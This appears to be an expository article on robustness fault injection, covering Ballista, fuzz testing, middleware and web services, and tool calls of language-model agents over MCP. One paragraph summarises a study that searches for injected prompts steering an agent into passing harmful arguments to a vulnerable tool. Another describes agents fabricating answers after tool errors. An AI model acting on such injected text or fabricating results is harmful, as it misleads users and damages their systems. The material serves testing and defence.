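# Robustness fault injection for the tool and API interfaces of language model agents

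## Tool interfaces, faults and robustness testing

Robustness fault injection tests a computer system by making something go wrong on purpose. The tester feeds a program malformed input, or makes a service it depends on fail, and records what the program does next. Engineers developed the method in the 1990s and 2000s on operating systems and on middleware, the software that connects programs across a network. Researchers now apply it to agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as calendars, databases, search engines and file systems. They sometimes time out or return errors, and occasionally they return a wrong answer that looks right. Researchers inject these faults at the boundary between agent and tool to measure how the agent responds.

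### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to schedule an hour with the auditors on Tuesday at three. The agent's language model can only produce output, so it cannot open the calendar itself. Its output may include a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The application declares which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to call one, but the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness, the code around the model, executes the tool calls and passes back the results.

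The harness begins by sending the model the user's message along with a description of every available tool. Each description holds a name, a sentence or two on what the tool is for, and a schema, which is the machine-readable description of the tool's parameters and their types. For a calendar tool called `create_event`, the schema might require a `title` (a string), a `start` (a string with date and time) and `minutes` (an integer). The model never receives the code behind the tool, so it has only this description to go on. A call then looks something like this:

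```json
{ "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": { "title": "Auditors", "start": "2026-12-08T15:00", "minutes": 60 } }
```

The harness reads the tool name and arguments from the call, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, often as a short string such as "Created event 4417, Tue 8 Dec, 15:00–16:00". If the operation fails, the harness adds the error message instead, flagged as an error. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call, or reaches a limit. Because each round resends the earlier ones, a wrong result stays in the model's input for the rest of the task unless the harness trims the history.

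Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The agent's harness contains an MCP client, which requests a server's list of tools with `tools/list` and invokes a tool with `tools/call`. The most important part of the standard for fault injection is its error reporting. The current text, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as an outage in a service the tool depends on or a date out of range. The server returns an execution error as an ordinary result with the `isError` field set to true, and the client should pass it to the model. The client can choose whether to pass on a protocol error.

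That division determines what an agent can learn from a mistake. Invalid arguments did not clearly belong to either group until Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* moved them all into the second, tool execution errors. Its example is a flight-booking tool whose schema can require a correctly formatted departure date but not a future one. When a model supplied a past date and the server returned a protocol error, the message stopped at the client and the model repeated the mistake. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typically filled in the year 2024 when the user had given only a day and a month, and repeated the identical request three times. Anyone who injects an error here therefore has to decide both what the error is and whether the model can read it.

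### Faults, failures and oracles

The vocabulary comes from research on dependable computing. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined a failure as the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, whether established or only presumed. Between the two they put the error, a corrupted part of the system's state that may or may not ever reach the outside. (Programmers more often use "error" for the message that announces a failure, as MCP does.)

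Under these definitions, one component's failure can be another component's fault. A mistake in a calendar server's time-zone code is a fault. A start time that the server has stored an hour early is an error, and a reply that lists the three o'clock meeting at two is a failure of the server. For the agent that receives it, the reply is an external fault, one that originates outside the agent. If the agent then tells the user to turn up at two, the agent has failed as well. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply this reading directly to MCP. They treat a server's failure as an external fault for the client, so they can inject it at the interface without touching any server's internals.

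Robustness testing assesses how well a system or component works when it meets invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions, which is how the IEEE's standard glossary defines robustness. Avižienis and colleagues define it more briefly as dependability with respect to external faults.

Every test also needs an oracle, a rule or program that decides whether the test passed. Robustness testing uses a simpler one than functional testing. A functional test calls `create_event` with sensible values and compares the outcome with a specification. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, explain what such testing tends to miss. A typical workload may never contain the strange values that a bug in another module would produce. Tests that aim to exercise every line of code can confirm that a check for invalid data runs, but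 they may not reveal that a check is missing. Robustness tests use strange values deliberately, and their specification is almost trivial: "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". The operating system reports a crash and a timer detects a hang, so the tester doesn't need to know what the function is for.

Checking only for crashes and hangs is easy, but a pass means little. A calendar function that accepts 30 February and returns nonsense still passes. The weakness is much worse when testing an agent, which can double-book an afternoon without crashing or hanging. Testers of agents therefore need a task-specific oracle, such as a program that compares the resulting calendar with the user's request.

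Security testing targets the same interface, but its faults are attacks, which Avižienis and colleagues classify as malicious external faults. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary who controls some of the text that an agent processes and wants the agent to pass a harmful argument to a vulnerable tool. Their system searches for prompts that achieve this. Iannillo and colleagues inject only accidental faults, such as misconfiguration, temporary outages and malformed output. Neither kind of result can replace the other, because an attacker needs only one input that works, however unlikely, while the value of an accident test depends a good deal on how closely its faults resemble those that tools really produce.

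### Two places to inject a fault

The calendar agent offers two places to put a fault, one on each side of the tool call.

At the first point, the tester takes the agent's place and sends bad arguments to the tool. `create_event` might receive a duration of minus 60 minutes, the words "an hour" where the schema requires an integer, no title, or a start date two years in the past. A robust server rejects each of these with an error that identifies the problem. A fragile one crashes, hangs, or creates an event of negative length and reports success. The test doesn't need a language model because the component under test is the server. The past date fits the schema, but it is worth testing because agents do send such dates, as the Cursor example shows.

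At the second injection point, the tester stands in for the tool to test the agent. Suppose the agent calls a `list_events` tool to check whether Tuesday afternoon is free, and the tester intercepts the reply. Replacing the reply with an error message or letting the call time out creates an explicit fault, in which the agent receives a sign that something went wrong. Returning an empty list when the afternoon is full creates a silent fault, in which the result looks successful and well formed but is wrong or incomplete. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures, but they reserve "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all, so the term's meaning varies between papers.

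After the explicit fault, the agent can try again, look for the information elsewhere, or tell the user that it could not check the calendar. Telling the user is an honest failure, because the user then knows the task is not done. If the agent instead says the afternoon is free, it has committed a fabrication, a final answer that states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The silent fault is harder to judge, since an empty calendar is plausible and the agent may have had no way to detect the error. Whether the agent deserves blame depends on what other information it could access, such as an invitation for the same hour in the user's mail.

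A fault in a tool's result can also spread to the arguments of a later call. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol keeps no session between calls, so a server that has to remember something, such as a half-filled shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model must copy into its next call. If a tester corrupts the identifier in the result, the server gets it back as a bad argument.

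Testers cannot use the second kind of injection on every tool. Most tools run in the application's own code, where a tester can alter a result before the model receives it. But for a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs both the tool and the loop on its own servers and feeds the output directly to the model, so the application's developer usually cannot alter it.

### Why the agent is an unusual thing to test

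Fault injectors for conventional programs already return false errors from shared libraries to the applications that call them. Fault injection for agent tools is new in that a language model receives the faked result.

A conventional program handles an error code with a branch that a programmer wrote in advance, and the test checks whether that branch exists and works. A language model instead receives the error as text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives two examples with the same error flag. In the first, the message is that a weather service is unavailable (HTTP 500), and the model is expected to tell the user. In the second, the message is that the required `location` parameter is missing, and the model is expected to make two or three corrected attempts before apologizing. Only the wording distinguishes the two cases for the model, so the wording is part of the fault, and two testers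 who both "inject an error" but phrase it differently have run different tests.

Tests of agents are also harder to repeat. Kropp and colleagues called their results highly repeatable because each test set up a known state, made a single call, recorded the response and cleaned up. A failing case could go straight into a bug report. Agents, however, can respond differently from the same starting point. Iannillo and colleagues draw their faults from a seeded random stream, so the same seed and history of tool calls produce the same faults, but whole runs still differ because the model's output varies. They repeat every task with three seeds and pair each faulty run with a fault-free one. A single run in which an agent books the wrong hour shows that the error can happen, but provides almost no evidence of how often it happens or whether the injected fault caused it.

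The agent also chooses its own next call, whereas in classic testing the tester chooses it. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella. The agent might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. A fault injected into the weather tool takes effect only in the first case. Iannillo and colleagues ran 450 trials with faults switched on, and no fault fired in 55 of them. In 17 of those 55, the agent had given a plausible answer without calling any tool. Counting those trials as survived faults overstates the agent's robustness.

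Robotics engineers ran into a related problem earlier. Koopman, who had spent years testing the robustness of traditional software, observed with Wagner and Le Goues that autonomy systems differ from such software in ways that call for new testing methods. They described robustness testing for autonomy systems as "relatively uncharted territory".

### Where the method came from

Fault injection began with hardware in the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and watched the effect. They did this because natural failures are hard to study. In *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer point out that a crash is destructive, its cause may have occurred long before, and its circumstances are very hard to recreate in a large system. Software injectors followed. Segall, Vrsalovic and colleagues (1988) presented an automated testing environment in *FIAT*.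 In *Fault injection experiments using FIAT*, Barton, Czeck and colleagues (1990) used it to inject faults and monitor the system's behaviour. University of Texas at Austin's *System evaluation using fault and error injection* describes FERRARI, an injector that first ran on SPARC workstations. Kropp and colleagues note that FIAT and FERRARI both relied on features of particular hardware, which made them hard to move to other machines.

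*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) describes the first Wisconsin fuzz tests, which fed random characters to Unix utilities in the autumn of 1988 and counted a failure when a program crashed or hung. Between a quarter and a third of the utilities failed. Reviewers were hostile, and the report was not published until 1990. Ballista, the Carnegie Mellon project that Kropp and colleagues described in 1998, also used crashes and hangs as its test oracle, but it chose inputs by the data type of each parameter and graded the severity of failures on a five-point scale called CRASH. Siewiorek, who worked on Ballista, had also worked on the earlier fault injection tool FIAT.

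## How Ballista generates malformed calls and grades the response

To test a function with Ballista, an engineer supplies its name and the data type of each parameter. Ballista then builds up to several thousand calls, makes them one at a time and records which ones crash or hang. Kropp and colleagues tried this on POSIX, a standard set of functions that Unix-like operating systems offer to programs. Philip Koopman, one of the project's leaders, remarked in Dizard's *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening* (1998) that the operating systems tested were mature commercial products, so the failures could not be blamed on student programmers.

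For example, the function `read()` copies bytes from an open file into memory. It takes three arguments: a file descriptor (a small integer that identifies the open file), a buffer (the address of the memory to fill) and a length (how many bytes to copy).

### Test values and the state behind them

The Ballista programmers wrote a pool of test values for each data type. The integer pool holds 0, 1, −1, the largest integer the machine can represent, its negative, and some powers of two and the integers just above and below them. The memory address pool includes NULL (the conventional "no address"), −1 treated as an address, and the addresses of memory the program has already released and of blocks of many sizes. Some addresses lie just before the end of a block, so a function that reads too far goes past the end. The strings include an empty one, one of 64 kilobytes, and one with formatting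 codes chosen to disrupt functions that print text.

The programmers chose these values based on their experience with past defects and their knowledge of compilers and operating systems. These pools are therefore educated guesses, and Kropp and colleagues acknowledge that the pools leave out many exceptional conditions.

Some test values, such as file descriptors, need setup before a call. Ballista therefore gives each value a constructor, code that does this setup, and a destructor, code that cleans up afterwards. For a read-only file descriptor, the constructor creates a file, opens it without write permission, and supplies the descriptor. Other constructors supply a descriptor for an empty file, a file whose reading position is already at the end, or a file that the constructor deleted after opening it. The destructor removes any file left over. For an integer, the constructor just returns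 the number and the destructor does nothing. The code for one value is typically one to fifteen lines of C.

Constructors let a single call test a complicated situation. To check how `read()` handles a deleted file, a tester would normally write a script that creates the file, opens it, deletes it and then calls `read()`. In Ballista, a constructor creates, opens and deletes the file, and testers can reuse it for any other function that takes a file descriptor.

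The method still misses failures that depend on a sequence of calls to the functions under test. Kropp and colleagues found plenty of failures without such sequences, but operating system functions may be a favourable case. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, describes a similar tool that some of the same researchers later built for robots. Of the 133 robot bugs that they could classify on this point, 74 appeared only when the test included further messages, either to put the robot's software in the right state beforehand or to keep it running until the bad value took effect.

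Because the test values belong to data types, the work of writing them doesn't grow in proportion to the number of functions. Kropp and colleagues needed 20 data types and 190 values to test 233 POSIX functions. Strings occur in 71 of those functions, buffers in 63 and ordinary integers in 55. The pools for `read()` also cover `write()` and `close()`, and `memcpy()`, which copies memory and doesn't involve files, can use the same buffers and lengths. When a function takes a type that has no pool yet, the tester can start with the pool for a more general type, such as plain memory addresses in place of addresses of a specific data structure.

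### Trying every combination

Ballista's simplest mode tries every value of each parameter with every value of the others. There are 13 file descriptors, 15 buffers and 16 lengths, so `read()` gets 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. In outline, the generated program looks like this:

```text
for each of 13 file descriptors f
  for each of 15 buffers b
    for each of 16 lengths n
      start a separate process
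      run the constructors for f, b and n
      call read(f, b, n)
      record a crash, a hang or a normal return
      run the destructors
```

To test another function with the same three parameter types, the tester changes only the name `read`.

Each test runs in its own process, so a crash ends only that test. Scripts can also pull the relevant constructors and destructors from the collection and assemble a small program that reproduces a single failure. Koopman told Dizard that this was the main advantage over CRASHME, an existing test suite that crashed operating systems with largely random input but could not show which input was responsible. The tests are still not fully isolated, because they share one operating system. On an older version of Digital Unix, two or three tests of `mq_receive()` in a row could crash the whole machine, probably because one call damaged the system's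 internal state or took effect late.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of tests. *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, published by Koopman, Sung and colleagues a year before the Ballista paper, used smaller pools and needed only 504 tests for `read()`. With the larger pools, most functions still needed fewer than 5,000 tests, which took less than a minute to run, but seven needed more. For those seven, Ballista runs a pseudo-random sample of 5,000 combinations, chosen deterministically so that it can be repeated exactly. Kropp and colleagues compared such samples with exhaustive runs and found that the failure rates differed by no more than one percentage point. Sampling is therefore good enough for estimating a failure rate, though it can miss a failure that only one or two combinations trigger.

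A tester could cut the number of tests much further by covering only pairs of values. The lengths and buffers of `read()` form 16 × 15 = 240 pairs, so a suite that includes every pair needs at least 240 tests, far fewer than 3,120. Hutchison and colleagues report that in practice a single input or a pair of inputs causes many of the errors that interface testing finds. However, Kropp and colleagues found that the full sweep sometimes exposed failures that a search over single parameters or pairs would have missed. They also objected to tools that ask the tester which combinations matter or are impossible. Robustness testing is meant to find the interactions that programmers thought unimportant or impossible, so excluding them in advance could remove the most useful tests.

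### Why the pools include valid values

A robustness test needs valid values as well as bad ones, because one bad argument can hide the failure that another would cause. For example, the function `write()` copies bytes from memory to a file. On several of the operating systems, a call to `write()` with a length of zero returned normally whatever the other arguments were, even with a NULL buffer, because there was nothing to write. With the same NULL buffer and a valid length above zero, the call crashed with a segmentation violation, the error that occurs when a program touches memory it may not use.

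If zero had been the only length in the pool, every test with a NULL buffer would have passed, and the tester would have concluded that `write()` handles bad addresses. A correctly handled exception can hide one the function handles badly. Each pool therefore needs some values the function accepts, so that execution gets past the first check and reaches the faulty argument.

Hutchison and colleagues had the same problem with robot messages. When they corrupted a timestamp, a sequence number or a version string, the receiving software usually rejected the whole message immediately, so they learned nothing about the other fields. They found more serious bugs when they left those fields unchanged.

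Because Ballista mixes in valid values, some test cases are legitimate calls. Others are odd but harmless, and some are plainly wrong. Ballista does not sort them into these groups, and its way of judging the result makes sorting unnecessary.

### The crash-or-hang oracle

Judging `read()` against a full specification would require stating the correct result for all 3,120 combinations, then doing the same for the other functions. Vendors of commercial software rarely supply such a specification, and writing one afterwards is expensive.

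Ballista's crash-or-hang rule lets the tester grade a call without working out whether it was valid. A valid call to `read()` should return some data and an invalid one should return an error code, but neither should make the calling program die or wait forever. The rule fails for functions that are supposed to end or interrupt a program, so Kropp and colleagues left out `exit()`, which never returns, and `kill()`, which sends a signal on purpose. They also left out functions with no parameters, because there is nowhere to put a bad value.

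This rule is stricter than POSIX, which requires an error for some bad inputs but leaves the behaviour undefined for others. Ballista counts a crash as a failure in both cases. The vendor of QNX, one of the operating systems tested, had regarded such crashes as bugs in the application that made the bad call, and Koopman and colleagues granted that this was true from a certain point of view. The clearest example in the vendors' favour is `longjmp()`, which makes a program jump to a location it saved earlier. It failed every test on Digital Unix, but POSIX doesn't require it to handle a nonsensical destination safely, and it is hard to see what else it could do. Kropp and colleagues replied that most of the other functions could plausibly have returned an error code. Koopman said that Ballista's findings were "not necessarily bugs in the strict software engineering sense". They show that a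 system is not robust, which is a weaker criticism than saying it violates its specification.

In other respects the rule is much too lenient, as tests on robots show. About 69% of the bugs that Hutchison and colleagues analysed showed up as crashes or hangs. That figure overstates the share of bugs the rule would catch, because many of the systems had no safety specification, so the testers could often check only for crashes and hangs. In one system that did have a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without any crash or hang. Another robot's software compared the current speed with a speed limit. When the speed was NaN ("not a number", the value that computers use for an undefined arithmetic result), the comparison always came out false. The software therefore never detected that the robot was over the limit, and the robot kept accelerating, a failure that Ballista's rule would have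 passed.

### The CRASH scale

A crashed computer disrupts the user much more than a hung program does, though both are failures. Koopman and colleagues defined five grades of failure, whose initials spell CRASH, according to the effect on the user. They graded the effect rather than the underlying defect because buyers of an operating system seldom have its source code and can't trace a failure to its cause.

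The test setup used two computers. The first ran the operating system under test, with one process making the calls and another, the starter, sending regular signals that it was still running. A watchdog program on the second computer monitored both processes and could distinguish most of the grades by which process had stopped responding.

| Grade | What happens | Example | How the tester detects it |
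|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The operating system crashes or hangs, or the failure spreads to other tasks | A call to `munmap()` on Irix 6.2 crashed the machine, and someone had to reboot it by hand | Both processes on the test computer stop responding |
| Restart | The calling task hangs until someone kills it | Some calls to `write()` on QNX with a NULL buffer never returned | The calling process stops responding, but the operating system still lists it as active |
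| Abort | The calling task ends abnormally | A function follows a NULL address and causes a segmentation violation | The calling process has terminated |
| Silent | The function reports no error when it should | A call to open a file with NULL as its name returns success | Someone finds a success in the log where an error belongs |
| Hindering | The function returns the wrong error code | The only bad argument is the file descriptor, but the code reports invalid memory | Someone finds an unsuitable error code in the log |

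A response that fits none of these grades is a pass. When a call has two bad arguments, the function may return an error code for either one, and only a code that fits neither counts as Hindering.

Ballista detects the first three grades automatically but not Silent or Hindering failures, because whether a value is invalid usually depends on the function receiving it. A descriptor for a file open only for reading is valid for `read()`, but `write()` should reject it. If both functions return success, only someone who knows what each one does can tell which result is wrong. The data type doesn't include that information, so the tester would have to add it for each function, which Ballista was designed to avoid. Kropp and colleagues wrote that they saw no way yet to detect these two grades at scale.

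Koopman and colleagues had counted Silent failures the year before, in a benchmark of 2,059 tests on a handful of common system calls, but even there they had to exclude some cases. Hardware generally protects memory in whole pages, so an operating system often can't detect that a program has read a few bytes past the end of its buffer. They thought it unfair to count this against the system, so they counted only the addresses 0 and −1. They also excluded calls such as `write()` with a length of zero, where the system can legitimately ignore the other arguments. In Ballista's full suite of 92,658 tests across 233 functions, a function with no recorded failures may still have failed silently many times.

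This gap is serious because the letters are ordered from most to least severe only for an ordinary workstation. A software developer may worry more about Silent failures, since each is a missed chance to catch a bug before the product ships. Silent failures also worry designers of fault-tolerant systems, which usually rely on a broken component stopping quickly and visibly so that another can take over. A component that hangs or continues with wrong data prevents this. Koopman and colleagues therefore refused to combine the grades into one weighted score. Their own results supported this choice, since FTX, the operating system of a line of high-availability computers, was substantially more robust than QNX overall but did worse on Silent failures.

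### The normalised failure rate

Within the grades that Ballista can detect, a single number is still useful for comparing systems. Adding up all the failures would give a misleading one, because functions with more parameters get more tests. Kropp and colleagues instead work out the percentage of failed tests for each function and take the mean of those percentages. If function *i* fails *f* of its *t* tests and there are *n* functions, the normalised failure rate is

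R = (f₁/t₁ + f₂/t₂ + … + fₙ/tₙ) / n

Suppose a system has only two functions: `read()`, which fails 312 of its 3,120 tests (10%), and a function that takes a single integer and fails 8 of 16 (50%). The normalised rate gives each function equal weight, including those that never fail, so here it is the mean of 10% and 50%, or 30%. Pooling the tests instead gives 320 failures in 3,136, or about 10%, and the second function has almost no influence on the result.

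On real systems, normalising can also lower the failure rate. Digital Unix 4.0 had 18,333 Abort and Restart failures in 92,658 tests, a pooled rate of about 20%, but its normalised rate was 15% because the functions with the most tests failed more often than the rest.

The rate leaves out Catastrophic failures because a system crash tended to destroy the test records. As a result, Irix 6.2 had a lower rate than SunOS 5.5 (12.6% against 14.6%), although Irix had a function that could crash the whole machine and SunOS had none. Anyone comparing systems by this rate has to look at Catastrophic failures separately.

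The failure rate also doesn't measure the number of bugs. Suppose `read()` has one defect, a missing check for a NULL buffer, that makes every call with a NULL buffer crash. NULL is one of 15 buffers, and it appears with each of the 13 descriptors and 16 lengths, so this one defect produces 208 failures. Koopman and colleagues expected this objection and defended counting failures. They argued that a buyer cares how many ways there are to trigger a failure, not how many defects cause them, and that finding the causes would take the vendor's help. They added that if one defect does account for hundreds of failures, the vendor can fix it easily and score much better with the next release. The argument is sound for someone choosing an operating system, but an engineer who has to repair one can learn little from the failure rate about how much work that will take.

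The rate also doesn't directly measure failures in normal use, and Kropp and colleagues state that they did not aim to predict them. Nearly every call to `read()` in normal use has an open file and a usable buffer, whereas Ballista's tests use a NULL buffer as often as any other buffer in the pool. The rate is the chance of failure for a function picked at random and given arguments picked at random from Ballista's own values. Adding more harmless values to the pools would lower it without any change to the software. For a particular application, one could weight each function by how often the application calls it. Kropp and colleagues considered weighting but decided that programs use POSIX in too many different ways for any general set of weights, and they recommended the rate mainly for comparing whole systems.

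## What robustness tests found in operating systems, middleware and web services

### POSIX operating systems

Kropp and colleagues ran Ballista on seven commercial operating systems and three free ones. A full run took about three hours on a workstation. The vendors did not all supply the same functions, so the number tested varies. The third column of the table shows how many functions never crashed or hung.

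| System | Functions tested | Functions with no recorded failure | Normalised failure rate | Function that crashed the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 108 (58%) | 9.99% | none |
| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 223 | 114 (51%) | 11.89% | `setpgid()` |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 104 (55%) | 12.54% | none |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 131 (58%) | 12.62% | `munmap()` |
| HP-UX B.10.20 | 186 | 92 (49%) | 13.05% | `mmap()` |
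| SunOS 5.5 | 233 | 129 (55%) | 14.55% | none |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 233 | 109 (47%) | 15.07% | none |
| NetBSD 1.3 | 182 | 83 (46%) | 16.39% | none |
| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 175 | 77 (44%) | 20.28% | none |
| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 77 (37%) | 22.69% | none |

Even on the best systems, about four functions in ten failed at least one test. The ten runs included roughly 730,000 tests and 150,000 recorded failures. More than 99% of the failures were Aborts, in which the calling program terminated abnormally. Only 861 were hangs, including 655 on QNX.

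System crashes were even rarer, but they were the most alarming result. On three systems, an ordinary program with no special access to the operating system's internals could crash the whole machine by calling a single function. HP-UX at least restarted by itself.

AIX had less than half the failure rate of QNX, but part of that gap may come from the different sets of functions the two vendors supplied. Kropp and colleagues also warned that the rate measures only one aspect of robustness, since the larger system may be designed to tolerate a function that fails. A system with a low rate can still have many Silent failures, which the tests did not count.

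### Estimating Silent failures by comparing systems

*Robustness testing*, an online overview of the field, reports that the Ballista researchers later extended the comparison to 15 Unix versions. They could also estimate Silent failures, which the crash-or-hang rule cannot detect, by comparing many systems' responses to the same call.

Suppose a test passes `write()` a descriptor for a file that is open only for reading. If most of the systems return an error code but one returns success, that one has probably accepted a bad argument without reporting it. The other systems' results serve as the reference, so nobody has to specify the correct answer in advance. Repeating the comparison over the whole test suite gives an estimated rate of Silent failures for each system.

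This estimate can be too low or too high. If every system accepts the bad value, the comparison finds nothing. Two systems can also behave differently and both be correct, as when a program asks `write()` to copy zero bytes from a NULL buffer and only one system reports an error.

The method also requires several independent implementations of the same interface. POSIX had unusually many, but a company's booking service normally has only one implementation, so its testers have nothing to compare it with.

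### Windows

Microsoft's Windows offered programs a different set of functions, called Win32. In *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000) ran more than two million Ballista tests on 237 functions and system calls across six Windows variants, with similar tests on Linux. Very simple C programs could completely crash Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows CE through several different functions. The tests caused no system crashes on Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux.

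Among the systems that did not crash, Linux handled bad arguments to system calls, which are requests to the operating system itself, much more gracefully than Windows NT and 2000. But those two Windows versions were more robust in the C library, a collection of routines for jobs such as copying text. Someone who tested only one of these layers would have picked the wrong system for a program that relied mostly on the other. Shelton and colleagues therefore advised against choosing an operating system based on one set of tests.

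### Random input from 1990 to 2020

The Wisconsin fuzz tests are cruder than Ballista because they feed random characters to whole programs. Their advantage is that the same group has repeated them over three decades.

| Year | Programs tested | Share that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unix utilities | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Utilities on seven commercial Unix systems | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux utilities | 9% |
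| 1995 | GNU utilities | 6% |
| 2000 | Windows NT applications, given valid mouse and keyboard input | 45% |
| 2006 | MacOS command-line utilities | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux utilities | 12% |
| 2020 | MacOS utilities | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD utilities | 19% |

In the second round, *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) tested more than 80 utilities. On the three commercial systems also tested in 1990, the failure rate fell from 29% to 23% for SunOS, from 33% to 18% for HP-UX and from 24% to 20% for AIX. Surprisingly, free software written by scattered volunteers failed much less often than the commercial products. The group's 2006 report, *Fuzz MacOS*, called this the most memorable result of the 1995 study. Miller and colleagues suggested several reasons, including the volunteers' skill and the larger range of machines that companies have to support, but their tests could not distinguish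 between them.

The 1995 study also tested graphical programs running under the X Window System on Unix. A mixture of random and legal input made 22 of 38 applications crash or hang. Legal input alone, equivalent to a user typing and clicking at random, made 10 of the 38 fail. In a smaller experiment, the group made requests for memory fail, and 25 of 53 programs crashed. This was an early case of injecting a bad result instead of a bad argument.

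The 2020 figures suggest that utilities have become less reliable since the earlier studies, though Miller and colleagues concluded more cautiously that "things have not gotten better". Part of the increase in failures probably comes from larger test inputs, which went up to about 100 megabytes, compared with 100 kilobytes in the older studies. Three of the nine Linux failures, in `as`, `dc` and `gdb`, needed inputs larger than the old maximum. Without them, the Linux failure rate would be 6 of 74, or 8%, close to the 9% of 1995. The same correction on MacOS still leaves at least 8 of 76 utilities failing, about 11%, so some increase over 2006 remains.

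The group also tested 14 utilities that programmers had rewritten in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Three of them were recorded as hanging, compared with one of the 14 standard versions, but two of the three were extremely slow rather than stuck. One would have needed an estimated 155 hours to process a single line of 93 million characters. The difference hardly matters to someone waiting for the output, and the study's 300-second timer could not detect it.

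### Middleware

Middleware puts a network between the caller and the function. CORBA, a standard that became popular in the 1990s, let a program call an object on another computer much as if it were local. Software called an object request broker (ORB) carried the call to the object and returned the answer. In *Robustness Testing and Hardening of CORBA ORB Implementations*, Pan, Koopman and colleagues (2001) combined robustness testing of these brokers with hardening, which means adding protection against the failures that tests reveal. Fernsler and Koopman (1999) had earlier tested the High Level Architecture (HLA), which connects separate simulators so that they can run together, in *Robustness testing of a distributed simulation backplane*. Both studies applied a method designed for operating system functions to interfaces with quite different purposes.

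Marsden, Fabre and Arlat (2002), in *Dependability of CORBA systems*, injected communication-level faults into requests to CORBA's standard services, which include one that finds objects by name and another that distributes notices of events. They compared several off-the-shelf implementations. A network fault can reach a service even when the calling program has done nothing wrong, so testing only bad arguments would miss such faults. Marsden and colleagues argued that a platform this complex needs several injection techniques.

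Middleware can also fail in more ways than a single function can. Besides crashes and hangs, Marsden and colleagues listed corrupted data, incorrect handling of exceptions, and messages that the broker loses or delivers twice. If a message is delivered twice, the receiving service may handle each copy correctly and still charge a customer twice. The CRASH scale has no obvious grade for this failure, since it describes one call and its response.

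In messaging middleware, the sender leaves a message for the receiver to collect and doesn't have to wait for an answer. *Advancing Software Services Robustness* (Laranjeiro, 2012), a University of Coimbra thesis, set out one test procedure for both this kind of middleware and web services. The procedure combines valid and invalid parameters, as Ballista does.

### Web services

The older web services in these studies used SOAP, a protocol for exchanging structured messages. Each SOAP service came with a machine-readable description of its operations, written in WSDL, and a tool could generate tests from this description. The Coimbra researchers first sent valid calls to learn how the service normally behaved. They then put invalid values into the same calls, compared the responses with the normal ones, and graded the failures on an adapted CRASH scale.

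*Automatic web service robustness testing from WSDL descriptions* showed that the SOAP processor, the software that unpacks each message, always blocks certain kinds of bad value, and that few kinds reach the service's own code. A tester who doesn't distinguish the processor from the service may credit the service with the processor's checks. Even so, most of the services the researchers tested on the internet had robustness problems.

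Most web interfaces now follow a looser style called REST, in which a program sends ordinary HTTP requests, usually with data in the JSON format. *A Black Box Tool for Robustness Testing of REST Services* (Laranjeiro, Agnelo and Bernardino, 2021) presents bBOXRT, which tests such services from the outside. It reads a description of the interface in the OpenAPI format, which lists operations and parameters much as a schema does for an agent's tool. It then sends valid requests and keeps the ones that succeed. It injects one fault at a time into each of these requests, such as a missing value, a number just beyond the permitted range or a string of unprintable characters. The researchers tested each fault three times, and an average of 2.8 of the three runs had the same outcome.

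They tested 52 services, which had 1,351 operations in total. Six were popular services, among them Google Drive, Spotify and Trello, and 40 came from a public directory. The rest were the management interface of Docker (which runs software in isolated containers), a commercial telephone service and four services built at the university. They found robustness problems in 26 of the services (50%) and 167 of the operations (12%).

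The researchers also reported 24,372 separate problems, though, as in Ballista's counts, one missing check can account for many of them. About 97% were Aborts and the rest were Hindering failures. The tool also injected several hundred strings designed to attack databases, so not every problem came from input that an honest caller might send by accident.

An Abort here is much milder than in the POSIX tests. The operation ended with an unexpected exception or error message, but the server could usually answer the next request. A typical sign is an HTTP status code in the 500s, which means that the server failed. The proper response to a bad argument is a code in the 400s, which means that the request was at fault.

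The results can't show that Silent failures were rare, because the tests produced 399,901 responses, too many for the researchers to read closely. They searched for obvious or suspicious signs of trouble, such as a database error in the response, and "optimistically" marked everything else as correct. They examined the other 68,372 responses in detail, and nearly all were failures. A service that accepted an impossible date and reported success would probably have been marked correct.

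Google Drive's operation for listing a file's permissions takes a page token, a string that marks where to continue a long list. When Laranjeiro and colleagues' tool replaced the token with random letters and digits, the service returned an internal server error with no explanation, although it handled other bad inputs to the same operation correctly. They graded this failure as Hindering. Three Spotify operations returned a general server error when a parameter was empty. The tool found no problems in Google Calendar, Trello or Giphy.

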